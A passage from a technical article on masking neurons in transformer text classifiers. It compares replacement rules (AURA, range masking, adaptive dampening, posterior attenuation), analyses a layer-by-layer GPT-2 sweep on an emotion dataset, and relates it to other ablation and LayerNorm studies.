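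AURA's drawback is that it leaves a neuron unchanged if its values are lower for the target class. The example neuron has an AUROC of 0.004, so it separates the two classes almost perfectly, but its values are lower for the target class and AURA leaves its activation at 2.5. If the other class were the target, the AUROC would be 0.996 and AURA would reduce the activation to 0.02. Favouring high values makes some sense before a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative inputs, which is where Suau and colleagues applied AURA. In the residual stream, however, a low value can mark a class just as well as a high one.

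### Masking only the target's range

The rules above treat all of a neuron's values alike. Range masking zeroes some of them and leaves the rest alone:

φ(x) = 0 if μ − τσ ≤ x ≤ μ + τσ, and φ(x) = x otherwise

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on the target class, and τ sets the width of the range. Haider and colleagues use τ = 2.5. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Store the layer's values by class and select the top-ranked neurons, as for neuron masking.
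2. Compute μ and σ for each selected neuron over the texts of the target class.
3. Set the neuron's range to μ ± 2.5σ.
4. On every new text, set a selected neuron to zero if its value lies inside its range. Otherwise leave it alone, and continue the run.

The last step doesn't use the new text's class, which is not available to the program. The mask is therefore selective only to the extent that a neuron's value indicates the class.

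For the example neuron, the range is 1.0 to 3.0, which contains 98.8 per cent of the target class's values. The activation of 2.5 is in this range, so it becomes zero. Only about 11 per cent of the second class's values fall in the range. If that class's mean were 2.4 instead of 3.5, about 93 per cent would, and range masking would be almost the same as neuron masking.

The classes have to be quite far apart for the method to help much. With equal standard deviations, the mask spares more than half of the second class only if the means differ by more than 2.5 standard deviations. Small losses also add up over a layer. If all 384 neurons in a 50 per cent mask on GPT-2 behaved like the favourable pair, an average text from the second class would still lose about 41 of them, compared with about 358 if they all behaved like the unfavourable pair.

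### Which activation levels have an effect

Range masking is useful only if different activation levels of the same neuron matter for different inputs. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested something close to this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each channel (a unit of an image network) to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image. They then measured how much of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

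The top 0.2 per cent of images accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the effect, the top 10 per cent for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent. Strong activations matter more than weak ones, but this is partly due to the method, since zeroing changes a channel most where its value is highest. The middle and lower levels also have effects. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a mask on the upper range could in principle affect the snow and skiing images and mostly spare the animal ones.

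In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected, in each layer, the 1 per cent of feed-forward hidden units whose values departed furthest from a normal distribution. They replaced these units' negative inputs to the nonlinear function with zero and left positive inputs unchanged. Accuracy on two grammar tests dropped sharply in the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and less so in Qwen3 8B.

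As a control, they did the same to the units closest to normal until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This required changing about 20 to 50 per cent of the units in each layer, depending on the model, and grammar stayed largely intact. In Llama, errors on eight tests of reasoning, comprehension and truthfulness rose by about 11 points on average with the control, compared with 4 with the original mask. The negative values of a few units seem to matter especially for grammar. This supports acting on part of a unit's range, but it also shows that units whose distributions are far from normal can be important.

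### How close to normal the values are

Haider and colleagues measured the skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) of the distributions separately for each class. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. They also rescaled each neuron's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and compared their cumulative distribution with that of a normal distribution. A neuron passed if the two never differed by more than 0.1.

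| Dataset | GPT-2, kurtosis | GPT-2, passing (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, kurtosis | Llama-3.2-3B, passing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.66 | 100.0 | 3.93 | 99.9 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 3.20 | 100.0 | 3.59 | 99.9 |
| AG-News | 3.21 | 99.2 | 3.41 | 99.9 |
| Emotions | 3.02 | 94.5 | 3.16 | 99.9 |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.94 | 97.8 | 3.99 | 91.3 |

Average skewness was within 0.01 of zero in all ten cases. On AG-News, the pass rate in GPT-2 was 79 per cent at layer 1, 95 per cent at layer 2 and at least 97 per cent from layer 3 on. (The figures for layer 12 match the AG-News row above almost to the last digit, which is further evidence that "the penultimate layer" in the main experiments means layer 12.)

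This is decent evidence that most distributions have a single broad hump, but weaker evidence that they are normal. The average skewness could be near zero because neurons that lean left cancel out neurons that lean right. The 10 per cent test is also lenient. A flat distribution passes because it differs from the normal curve by at most about 0.06. A distribution with two equal humps also passes when their centres are 2.7 times each hump's standard deviation apart. Haider and colleagues argue that values in disconnected islands would have shown up in the scores, but two equal humps would have to be about four standard deviations apart to fail.

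The units that Kong and colleagues studied don't directly contradict these results. They pooled values from all kinds of tokens, and a neuron whose activations are normally distributed within each class will not be normal overall if the class means differ. Still, their finding makes a pass rate of 99 per cent less reassuring, because the remaining 1 per cent could matter a great deal. Pochinkov and colleagues likewise found a minority of attention neurons with unusually shaped activation distributions, including one with two peaks, neither at zero.

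Range masking doesn't need a normal distribution, because at least 84 per cent of a neuron's values lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean whatever the distribution's shape. The separation between classes is more important. On DBPedia-14, as on Emotions, overlaps below 25 per cent were much more common in GPT-2 (66.7 per cent of comparisons) than in Llama (26.8 per cent).

### How wide to make the range

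To choose τ, Haider and colleagues varied it in GPT-2 on AG-News. They published the accuracy and confidence that remained after masking, so the drops below are relative to the unmasked model's averages in their main results (94.5 per cent accuracy and 93.3 per cent confidence). The second column gives the share of a normal distribution that each range would contain.

| τ | Normal values inside (%) | Target accuracy drop | Auxiliary accuracy drop | Auxiliary confidence drop |
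|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 63.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 86.6 | 26.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 2.1 | 96.4 | 32.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 2.4 | 98.4 | 33.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 2.7 | 99.3 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 3.3 | 99.9 | 34.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 4.5 | 100.0 | 34.8 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The damage to the target class levels off near 2.4, as expected, because once the range contains nearly all of the target's values, widening it can only catch values from other classes. Auxiliary accuracy declines only slightly until about 2.7 and then falls faster, so Haider and colleagues chose 2.5.

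The exact width does not seem to matter much. Selectivity for accuracy is between 31 and 33 points for every τ from 2.1 to 3.3, and selectivity for confidence stays close to 30. But the auxiliary classes have no safe zone, since their confidence starts to fall well before their accuracy does.

These results have limited generality because they come from one model and one dataset, and because the paper doesn't state how many neurons the mask covered. The mask probably covered fewer neurons than in the main experiment, where range masking 50 per cent of the neurons lowered target accuracy by 84.9 points.

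The best width may also depend on how many neurons are masked. In a separate test on Llama with AG-News, Haider and colleagues set τ to 1 and masked all the neurons instead of the top 30 per cent. Target accuracy fell by 93.1 points on average, about the same as the 93.5 points in their main experiment with τ = 2.5, but the auxiliary drop was 30.1 points instead of 48.4. The two experiments used different samples of texts and possibly different layers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes narrow ranges on many neurons worth testing.

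### Softer masks inside the range

Range masking treats a value at the edge of the range like one at the centre. Haider and colleagues therefore also proposed adaptive dampening, which suppresses values more the closer they are to the target mean. Inside the range,

φ(x) = β × |x − μ| / (2.5σ) × x

and outside it φ(x) = x. They set β to 0.5 for all neurons. The example activation of 2.5 lies halfway between the mean and the edge, so the factor is 0.25 and the output is about 0.63. At the mean the output is zero, and at the edge half of the activation remains.

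This rule still ignores the other classes. A value close to the target mean goes almost to zero even if it is equally common elsewhere. Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, takes the other classes into account. Let f(k, x) be the density of the neuron's values for class k at x, meaning the height of that class's curve. For target class c, Bayes' rule then gives

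π(x) = f(c, x) / [f(1, x) + f(2, x) + … + f(n, x)]

which is the probability that the value came from the target class if all n classes are equally common. Inside the range of μ ± 2.5σ, APP removes that proportion of the activation:

φ(x) = [1 − π(x)] × x

The rule changes nothing outside the range, because too few examples fall there to estimate the densities reliably. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate each density from a histogram with 2,048 bins. This is much faster but less precise than comparing a new value with every stored one. They apply the rule to all neurons in the layer, so they don't have to choose what share of neurons to include.

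At 2.5, the target's curve in the example is about 10.4 times as high as the other, so the probability is 0.91 and the activation falls from 2.5 to about 0.22. If the second mean were 2.4, the probability would be 0.32 and the activation would fall to 1.70, but the outputs of range masking and adaptive dampening would not change.

Because APP assumes that classes are equally common, it removes too much of the activation when the target class is rare. If the second class were nine times as common as the target, the actual probability at 2.5 would be 0.54, and removing that proportion would leave 1.16. APP also removes more when there are fewer classes. A neuron with the same distribution for every class carries no class information, yet APP halves its activation if there are two classes and removes a fourteenth of it if there are 14.

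### One neuron under every rule

The table shows the output for four activations of the example neuron, with the second class's mean at 3.5 and an assumed average of 0.5 on general text.

| Rule | x = 2.0 | x = 2.5 | x = 2.9 | x = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean on general text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed scaling, α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Fixed scaling, α = 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
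| AURA | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| Range masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.10 |
| Adaptive dampening, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 3.10 |
| APP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.10 |

The last three rules differ most clearly in the column for 2.9. That value is inside the target's range, but it is about four times as likely to come from the second class. Range masking zeroes it anyway, adaptive dampening removes more than half of it, and APP leaves 80 per cent.

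### Edges, labels and overlap

Between 2.9 and 3.1, the output of range masking jumps from zero to the full value. Two nearly identical texts can therefore produce very different vectors if an activation falls just inside the range for one and just outside for the other. Adaptive dampening halves the jump, and setting β to 1 would remove it but weaken the mask. With APP, the jump is only about 0.26 at the upper edge of the example range, because most values there belong to the second class. At the lower edge, nearly all values belong to the target class, so the output jumps from almost zero to 1.0. Below that edge, APP leaves values intact even though they almost certainly come from the class it should remove.

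All the class-specific rules also need labelled examples. Range masking and adaptive dampening need them for the target class, AURA needs examples from outside that class too, and APP needs a separate set for every class. A moderate number is enough. With the 400 target texts that Haider and colleagues used for pronouns and punctuation, the standard error of the example's upper edge would be about 0.04. A change in the kind of text is probably a greater risk, since ranges measured on news reports may not fit casual messages about the same subjects.

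Overlap between classes is the hardest problem, and Haider and colleagues name it as a limitation of their method. The class information may lie in a combination of neurons rather than in any single one. Suppose two classes differ by 0.4 standard deviations in each of 100 neurons, and the neurons vary independently within a class. In every neuron, the range for one class would then contain about 98 per cent of the other's values, so range masking could hardly tell them apart. But the sum of the 100 values would differ by four standard deviations, enough for a simple probe to classify about 98 per cent of texts correctly. No choice of range fixes this, because range masking is applied to each neuron separately.

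## Sweeping the layers and reading the profile

Once a researcher has settled on a ranking, a share of neurons and a replacement rule, the layer is the only thing left to vary. A sweep applies the same recipe at every layer in turn, always at one layer at a time:

1. Run the unmasked model on the labelled test texts and record accuracy and confidence for every class. These baselines serve for all layers.
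2. Pick a layer. Using training texts, rank its neurons for each class and, for range masking, compute each neuron's range.
3. Mask the top-ranked neurons for one target class, run all the test texts and record the four measures.
4. Repeat step 3 with each of the other classes as the target, then move on to the next layer.
5. Plot the target drop and the auxiliary drop against the layer, for each class as well as on average.

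"The same mask" therefore means the same selection rule. Haider and colleagues' algorithm takes both the ranking and the ranges from the layer it is about to mask, so it may zero different neurons after layer 3 than after layer 12.

Sweeping a 12-layer model with six classes and two kinds of mask takes only 144 masked runs and one baseline. It takes little more work to count how often the masked model gives each label and to repeat every run with a random mask of the same size. The published GPT-2 sweep includes neither check, and both would have settled questions that its results raise.

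### Twelve layers of GPT-2

Haider and colleagues swept GPT-2 on Emotions, masking 20 per cent of the neurons (about 154 of 768) at each layer. They report all four measures for each class but no averages, so the figures below are calculated from their class rows.

Take neuron masking at layer 10. With classes 0 to 5 as the target, accuracy on the target fell by 73.3, 38.9, 23.0, 43.4, 48.9 and 30.6 points, which averages 43.0. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 10.5, 17.8, 11.6, 8.1, 18.8 and 15.7 points, which averages 13.8. The difference is the selectivity. The spread is the standard deviation of the six target drops. If d(c) is the drop for class c and D is the mean of the six, then

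spread = √{[(d(0) − D)² + … + (d(5) − D)²] / 6}

which gives 15.9 points here. All figures in the table are percentage points of accuracy. Selectivity is calculated before rounding, so it can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the printed drops.

| Layer | Neuron masking: target drop | Auxiliary drop | Selectivity | Spread | Range masking: target drop | Auxiliary drop | Selectivity | Spread |
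|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 33.0 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 71.9 | 84.0 | −12.2 | 33.3 | 50.7 | 55.9 | −5.2 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 70.8 | −5.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 49.6 | −8.4 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 63.3 | 59.0 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 | −7.0 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 77.3 | −8.7 | 26.1 | 38.4 | 37.5 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
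| 7 | 66.1 | 75.4 | −9.3 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 42.6 | −6.8 | 21.3 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 44.5 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 32.4 | 25.3 | 7.2 | 23.5 |
| 9 | 50.9 | 44.3 | 6.6 | 23.4 | 56.5 | 43.7 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 43.0 | 13.8 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 53.3 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 36.8 |
| 11 | 51.4 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 23.2 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| 12 | 57.1 | 6.0 | 51.1 | 9.6 | 57.0 | 4.5 | 52.5 | 9.6 |

Under neuron masking, GPT-2's target drop is between 63 and 72 points in layers 2 to 7, but the auxiliary column rules out the conclusion that the model holds its emotion classes there. Layer 3 has the largest target drop of any layer, yet the other classes drop even more, by 84.0 points on average. At that depth the mask breaks the classifier as a whole, whichever class it is meant to remove.

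Selectivity stays between −12.2 and 14.5 points up to layer 9 and is clearly higher only in the last three layers. Later masks are more selective mainly because they do less damage elsewhere. Between layers 9 and 12, the auxiliary drop falls by 38 points, while the target drop rises by only about 6.

Haider and colleagues come to a similar reading. They describe layers 2 and 3 as extremely damaged and layers 4 to 8 as inconsistent, and they choose layer 12 for its balance of a substantial target drop and little harm to other classes. (Layer 12 is probably also what their main text calls "the penultimate layer".)

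### The same profile in confidence

Selectivity has much the same profile across layers when measured by confidence. Under neuron masking, it stays between −13.4 and 11.2 points in layers 1 to 9, and is 36.2 points in layer 10, 27.8 in layer 11 and 52.4 in layer 12.

The target's confidence falls by 56.0 points at layer 10, almost the same as at layer 9 (54.9) and layer 11 (56.3), even though its accuracy falls by less there (43.0 points) than at either neighbour. With class 2 as the target, accuracy at layer 10 falls by only 23.0 points and confidence by 51.3. Many of those texts evidently keep their correct label by a small margin, so the smaller accuracy drop reflects that margin more than what layer 10 contains.

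The target class's drop in confidence is nearly constant from layer 8 to layer 12, between 54.9 and 57.6 points. Over the same layers, the drop for the other classes shrinks from 48.5 to 5.2 points, with a temporary increase at layer 11.

### When the masked model gives one answer

Some rows look like mistakes because the mask was meant to remove one class but mostly damages the others. At layer 2, masking the top neurons for class 1 raises accuracy on that class from 93.3 to 98.6 per cent and lowers accuracy on all other texts from 93.1 to 11.2 per cent. At layer 7, masking the top neurons for class 5 raises accuracy on that class from 85.1 to 95.7 per cent and lowers accuracy on the rest from 93.4 to 12.4 per cent. Class 5 shows a milder version of this effect at layer 3.

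This is probably because the masked model now predicts the same class for almost every text. A classifier that always predicts class 5 scores 100 per cent on class 5 and zero on everything else. It also correctly classifies the class 5 texts that the intact model misclassified, so accuracy on that class can rise above the baseline. At layer 7 the mask "corrects" about 70 per cent of the earlier errors on class 5, but it seems unlikely that the model became better at recognising that class while it became worse at recognising the others.

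This remains an inference because the published results don't include the labels that the masked model predicted. The model might instead still classify class 5 texts correctly while giving the other texts several different wrong labels. Counting the predicted labels would distinguish the two explanations.

The other masks at layer 2 support the one-answer explanation. Class 1 makes up about a third of the Emotions dataset, and the auxiliary averages evidently weight each class by its number of texts. (The starting accuracies of classes 1 to 5 have a simple average of 89.9 per cent, but the table of baselines gives 91.5.) If the model answered "class 1" to every text, accuracy on the auxiliary texts would be between 35 and 47 per cent when any other class was the target. The observed figures are between 42 and 53 per cent. So the model probably defaults to class 1 under all six masks, and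 the results look strange only when class 1 is the target.

A model can have high selectivity even if it always gives the same answer. Excluding the mask for class 1, the other five masks at layer 2 have an average selectivity of 34.8 points, higher than the average at any layer except 12. A model that always answered "class 1" would score about 37 on the same five masks, only because that answer is wrong for every target class and right for the largest auxiliary class.

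Averaging selectivity over all the classes removes most of this false selectivity. If a mask does the same damage whatever its target, and the classes are equal in size, each class's drop has equal weight as a target drop and in the auxiliary averages, so the mean selectivity is exactly zero. With classes as unequal as those in Emotions, the mean is not exactly zero. It would be about +14 points if the masked model always answered "class 1", and about −15 if it always answered "class 5", which has under 4 per cent of the texts.

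The layer 2 average of 14.5 is close to the first figure, and the layer 3 average of −12.2 is fairly close to the second. No average in layers 1 to 9 lies clearly outside this band under either mask, so the averages provide no good evidence of class-specific effects before layer 10.

At layer 8, the neuron mask for class 0 lowers accuracy on that class by 77.6 points and on the others by 20.9. A model that always gave the same answer couldn't produce this result, since even always answering "class 1" would lower accuracy on the others by about 44 points. Class 0 therefore seems to be partly separated from the rest by this layer, but the mean hides this because the masks for the other five classes do much more harm.

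### Spread across classes

The spread column measures how differently the six classes respond. Haider and colleagues report one fine-tuned GPT-2, so the column can't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The spread peaks at layer 11 under both kinds of masking, even though the classes become easier to separate with depth. Under neuron masking, it starts at about 9 points in layer 1, where the mask has little effect on any class. It then moves up and down before reaching 38.0 at layer 11, and falls to about 10 at layer 12, where the mask works on all six classes. Under range masking, it climbs almost steadily to 38.4 at layer 11, then drops to 9.6 at layer 12.

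The neuron masks at layer 11 show what a mean can conceal:

| GPT-2, Emotions, layer 11, 20% of neurons masked | Target drop | Auxiliary drop |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| Class 1 | 80.0 | 7.8 |
| Class 2 | 89.7 | 41.6 |
| Class 3 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Class 4 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| Class 5 | −4.7 | 13.1 |

At layer 11 the mean target drop is 51.4 points, but every class differs from that mean by at least 15 points. The layer 11 mask is excellent for class 1, better than the one at layer 12. For class 0 it harms the other classes more than the target, and for class 5 it does nothing useful. A researcher interested only in class 1 would choose layer 11, while one going by the average across classes would choose layer 12.

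Layer 12 is more even. Without its one outlier, the mask for class 5, the average auxiliary drop there is only 1.2 points.

### Where range masking departs from neuron masking

At layer 12 the two masks damage the target class almost equally (57.0 and 57.1 points), and range masking damages the other classes slightly less. Range masking zeroes only some of the values that neuron masking zeroes, so it might seem to have this advantage at every layer.

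At layer 10 the advantage reverses, with range masking lowering accuracy on the other classes by 22.8 points and neuron masking by 13.8. The masks for classes 2 and 3 account for most of this. Each lowers accuracy on the other classes by about 40 points, compared with about 12 and 8 points under neuron masking. For classes 4 and 5, range masking still does less damage than neuron masking. Zeroing fewer values can evidently do more harm when later layers process the result, so range masking's advantage at layer 12 doesn't carry over to other depths.

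In the early layers, range masking causes a smaller target drop than expected. If a neuron's values are roughly normal, its range contains about 99 per cent of the target's values, so a target text should have only about two of its 154 masked neurons outside their ranges. Range masking should then cause almost as large a drop as neuron masking. This holds at layer 12, but in layers 1 to 8 the drop is 11 to 52 points smaller with range masking. At layer 2 it is 15.4 points instead of 67.7.

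Perhaps a few very large coordinates fall outside their ranges more often than a normal curve predicts, and leaving them unmasked keeps the model working. The ranges, which come from training texts, may also fit the test texts badly at these depths. Or the two procedures may differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe. Recording how many neurons each mask zeroes per text would help narrow this down. Until then, the mild early profile under range masking is weak evidence that the method itself is selective in the early layers.

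These results come from one model, one dataset and one share of neurons, and it is unknown how much they would change with a second training run of GPT-2. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes sweeps that remove a single direction, found by a probe, at every layer of fine-tuned models. Each model was trained with four random seeds, and the layer with the highest score changed with the seed, so it is safer to report a full profile than one best layer.

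The same study compares each ablation with the removal of random directions at the same layer, and it divides the drop by the amount the model could lose:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Dividing in this way helps to compare datasets with different numbers of classes. A fall in accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent takes a two-class model all the way to chance, but a 14-class model only about halfway.

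### Zero and mean ablation of whole layers

The sweep on GPT-2 used only zero as the replacement value, so it can't show whether another value would produce the same profile. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested this for whole layers in language models that split the usual residual stream in two, with one stream to store context and another to predict the next token. Kim replaced one layer's contribution to one stream at a time, using either zero or the contribution's average over 256 held-out sequences, and measured how much the model's loss on ordinary text rose.

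The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both methods put the layers in exactly the same order of importance. Across five models and both streams, it was between 0.86 and 1.00. The sizes agreed much less well. This table gives the results for the context stream, with the loss in nats per token:

| Model | Rank correlation of the two profiles | Rise in loss, layer 1 set to zero | Rise in loss, layer 1 set to its mean |
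|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, 12 layers | 0.97 | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | 0.97 | 4.59 | 8.33 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | 0.89 | 3.85 | 6.16 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 layers | 0.97 | 5.71 | 6.60 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | 1.00 | 3.79 | 4.03 |

("Two-tower" and "Sequential" models have separate weights for the two streams and differ in which context layer the prediction stream reads.)

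Nats are logarithmic, so a rise in loss of 3.45 nats divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 31, and a rise of 0.80 divides it by about 2. Zero replacement does far more damage than mean replacement in the first model, but less in the other four. Kim points out that mean replacement removes position-specific information but also inserts a nonzero vector, and concludes that the relative importance of layers is more reliable than the raw increase in loss.

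For the top context layer of the larger Sequential model, changing the random seed altered the measured effect about fourfold, while changing the replacement value altered it by about a quarter at most. Setting the layer to zero raised the loss by 2.26 nats in one training run and 0.56 in another, and replacing it with the mean raised the loss by 2.38 and 0.71. Kim counts an effect as replicated only if both seeds agree in sign and differ by no more than a factor of 1.5. By that rule, only the direction of this effect replicated.

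These results are encouraging for layer profiles in general, but they don't apply directly to the GPT-2 profile, because Kim removed what a single layer adds and measured language-model loss, whereas Haider and colleagues zeroed coordinates of everything accumulated up to a given layer and measured classification. A mean-replacement sweep on Emotions would be easy to run and would show whether layers 2 to 7 still look so fragile.

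### Blocking attention in early or late layers

An older approach cuts the paths between tokens and leaves the vectors unchanged. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to study how GPT2-XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) classify texts from a few solved examples in the prompt. They hypothesised that the label words in those examples, such as "Positive" after a film review, first collect information from the preceding text and later pass it to the position that gives the answer.

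To test the first half, they zeroed the attention from each label word to all earlier words in either the first five layers or the last five, on 1,000 inputs from each of four datasets. They compared the outputs with those of the intact model on two measures. Label loyalty is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same. Word loyalty is the intersection over union of the five most likely next words before and after masking.

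Blocking the first five layers changed the output strongly, but blocking the last five, or a larger number of late layers, had a negligible effect. Cutting off randomly chosen words also hardly changed the output.

One AG-News text shows why both measures are necessary. With the first five layers blocked, the model still predicted the label "World", so label loyalty was unaffected. But word loyalty was zero, because the five likeliest words had changed from a list beginning with "World" and "Technology" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A".

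Wang and colleagues tested the second half of the hypothesis by measuring how well the answer position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, came close to 0.8 in the deep layers, and the early layers contributed very little to the cumulative total. This evidence is correlational. In a further test, they replaced the solved examples with the stored vectors of the label words and the formatting around them. GPT-J then gave the same label as before on 89.1 per cent of inputs, compared with 49.0 per cent when random words replaced the label words.

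For the same task, then, cutting the paths into the label words gives an early profile, while following the path from the label words to the answer gives a late one. By contrast, the GPT-2 sweep masks only the token that gives the answer and leaves every other token's vector intact. A layer profile always describes one intervention at one position, so the question of which layers do the classification may have no single answer.

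Wang and colleagues also blocked five layers together, and a sweep of single layers might have found much less. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines how often a model takes a shortcut through names after the names had been swapped. Blocking attention to the names in one layer at a time reduced the shortcut rate by at least five points in four layers, and the largest reduction was 41.2 points, in layer 16. Blocking a window of four layers together had a larger effect than blocking any single layer, apparently because several layers read the name and each carries part of it. Any sweep that masks one layer at a time can miss information spread across layers in this way, so it is sensible to repeat the sweep with windows of two to four layers.

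The profile also depends on the task. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) compares zero-ablating selected token vectors with zero-ablating an equal number of random ones on two classification tasks. Vectors from early layers mattered much more for tagging parts of speech, and those from late layers mattered more for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Emotions is closer to the second task, so its gain in selectivity in late layers may not hold for grammatical classes.

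### Recent work on text and image classifiers

Few recent studies sweep a classifier the way Haider and colleagues did, but two from 2026 bear on the same question using other methods.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a 12-layer DeBERTa model that sorts prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a language model. They scored each attention head without ablating it. For head h in layer k, the score is

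S(k, h) = Δ(k, h) × C(k, h) × α(k)

Here Δ is the head's output projected onto the direction that separates the two classes at the readout, C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the total across layers. A head with a positive score pushes the classification towards "injection", and one with a negative score pushes it towards "benign".

On 30,000 prompts, most of the highest-scoring heads were in the last two layers. The change in the final layers was sharpest for prompts the model misclassified. When it mistook a harmless prompt for an attack, the "injection" signal jumped in those layers. Averaging the profile over all texts would blur this difference, so it can be worth plotting correct and incorrect predictions separately.

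Ablation had a more modest effect. Removing six dominant heads lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by between 0.007 and 0.015. Depending on how Bouger and colleagues chose the heads, the model missed between 117 and 273 more attacks out of roughly 10,000. They suggest that other parts of the network compensate. The head score may also favour late layers, because it projects every head's output directly onto the final readout, although the layers in between can transform an early head's output. They name this as the method's main limitation.

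For images, Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, looked for layers that a classifier can do without. They compare the vectors entering and leaving a layer by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changes the direction of the vectors, which makes it a candidate for removal. Plotting these values against depth gives a profile without any ablation. In DINOv2-Giant, an image model, removing eight of the 40 layers at once without retraining reduced ImageNet-1K accuracy by less than 1 per cent of its starting value.

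Redundancy varied by architecture and was greatest in DINOv2, where removing whole layers did less harm than removing only the attention or only the feed-forward blocks. Which of these two components was more dispensable also varied by model.

This result doesn't conflict with the severe damage in the middle layers of GPT-2, because skipping a layer leaves the stream intact, while masking removes some of the stream's coordinates. A layer can add almost nothing at a depth where the stream holds everything the classifier needs. Masking the stream there would then cause severe damage, even though skipping the layer would cause almost none.

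## Why the same mask acts differently at different depths

In the GPT-2 sweep on Emotions, the same masking rule breaks the whole classifier at layer 3 but removes single classes at layer 12 with fairly little damage to the others. Algebra explains much of the layer 12 result, because only a normalisation step and a linear readout lie between the mask and the prediction. The effect at earlier layers can't be derived this way. Some measurements narrow down the causes there, but the most interesting explanation, that a few very large coordinates are responsible, is still a hypothesis.

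### The last layer, derived

Let x be the vector after the last layer, at the token that the label comes from. GPT-2's final normalisation, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean m of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation λ. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ(j) and adds a learned offset β(j):

y(j) = γ(j) × [x(j) − m] / λ + β(j)

The readout multiplies each y(j) by a weight for class k and adds up the products. To shorten the formula, let u(j, k) be that weight times the gain, minus the average of this product over all coordinates (subtracting the average takes care of m). Let b(k) collect the constant terms, which are the same for every text. The score of class k is then

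s(k) = b(k) + [u(1, k) x(1) + … + u(d, k) x(d)] / λ

Now set some of the coordinates to zero. Let D(k) be the sum of u(j, k) x(j) over the masked coordinates, R(k) the same sum over the rest, and λ′ the standard deviation after masking. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

s′(k) − s(k) = −D(k)/λ + (1/λ′ − 1/λ) R(k)

The D(k) term is the direct loss, which is what the masked coordinates had contributed to the score. The R(k) term comes from normalisation, which multiplies what remains of every class's score by the same factor, λ/λ′. This rescaling cannot change which class scores highest unless the top scores are close and the constants b(k) reverse their order. When a mask at this depth changes a label, the direct loss is therefore nearly always the cause.

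Suppose the vector has four coordinates with the values 6, 2, −1 and −7. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 4.74. The readout weights are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 for sport, and −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for business, with no constants. After normalisation, sport scores 1.69 and business 0.21, which gives sport a probability of 81 per cent. If normalisation kept the old standard deviation, zeroing the first coordinate would lower the sport score by 0.63, raise the business score by 0.63 and reduce the probability of sport to 55 per cent. But zeroing the coordinate also reduces the standard deviation to 3.35, which makes both scores 1.41 times as large and the probability 57 per cent.

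The rescaling can be much larger than in this example. If the mean is close to zero and the masked coordinates account for a share q of the vector's squared length, the factor is 1/√(1 − q). A mask that removes three quarters of the squared length therefore doubles the remaining coordinates. Ranking by mean activation picks coordinates with large values, so q will usually exceed the share of neurons masked.

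In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error caused by skipping this step. They removed each attention head's output from the final vector of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and compared the true change in the correct token's score with an estimate that kept λ fixed. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent). The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to run without LayerNorm. The 49 per cent may overstate the effect on predictions, though, because it includes shifts that change all tokens' scores by the same amount, which don't affect the softmax output.

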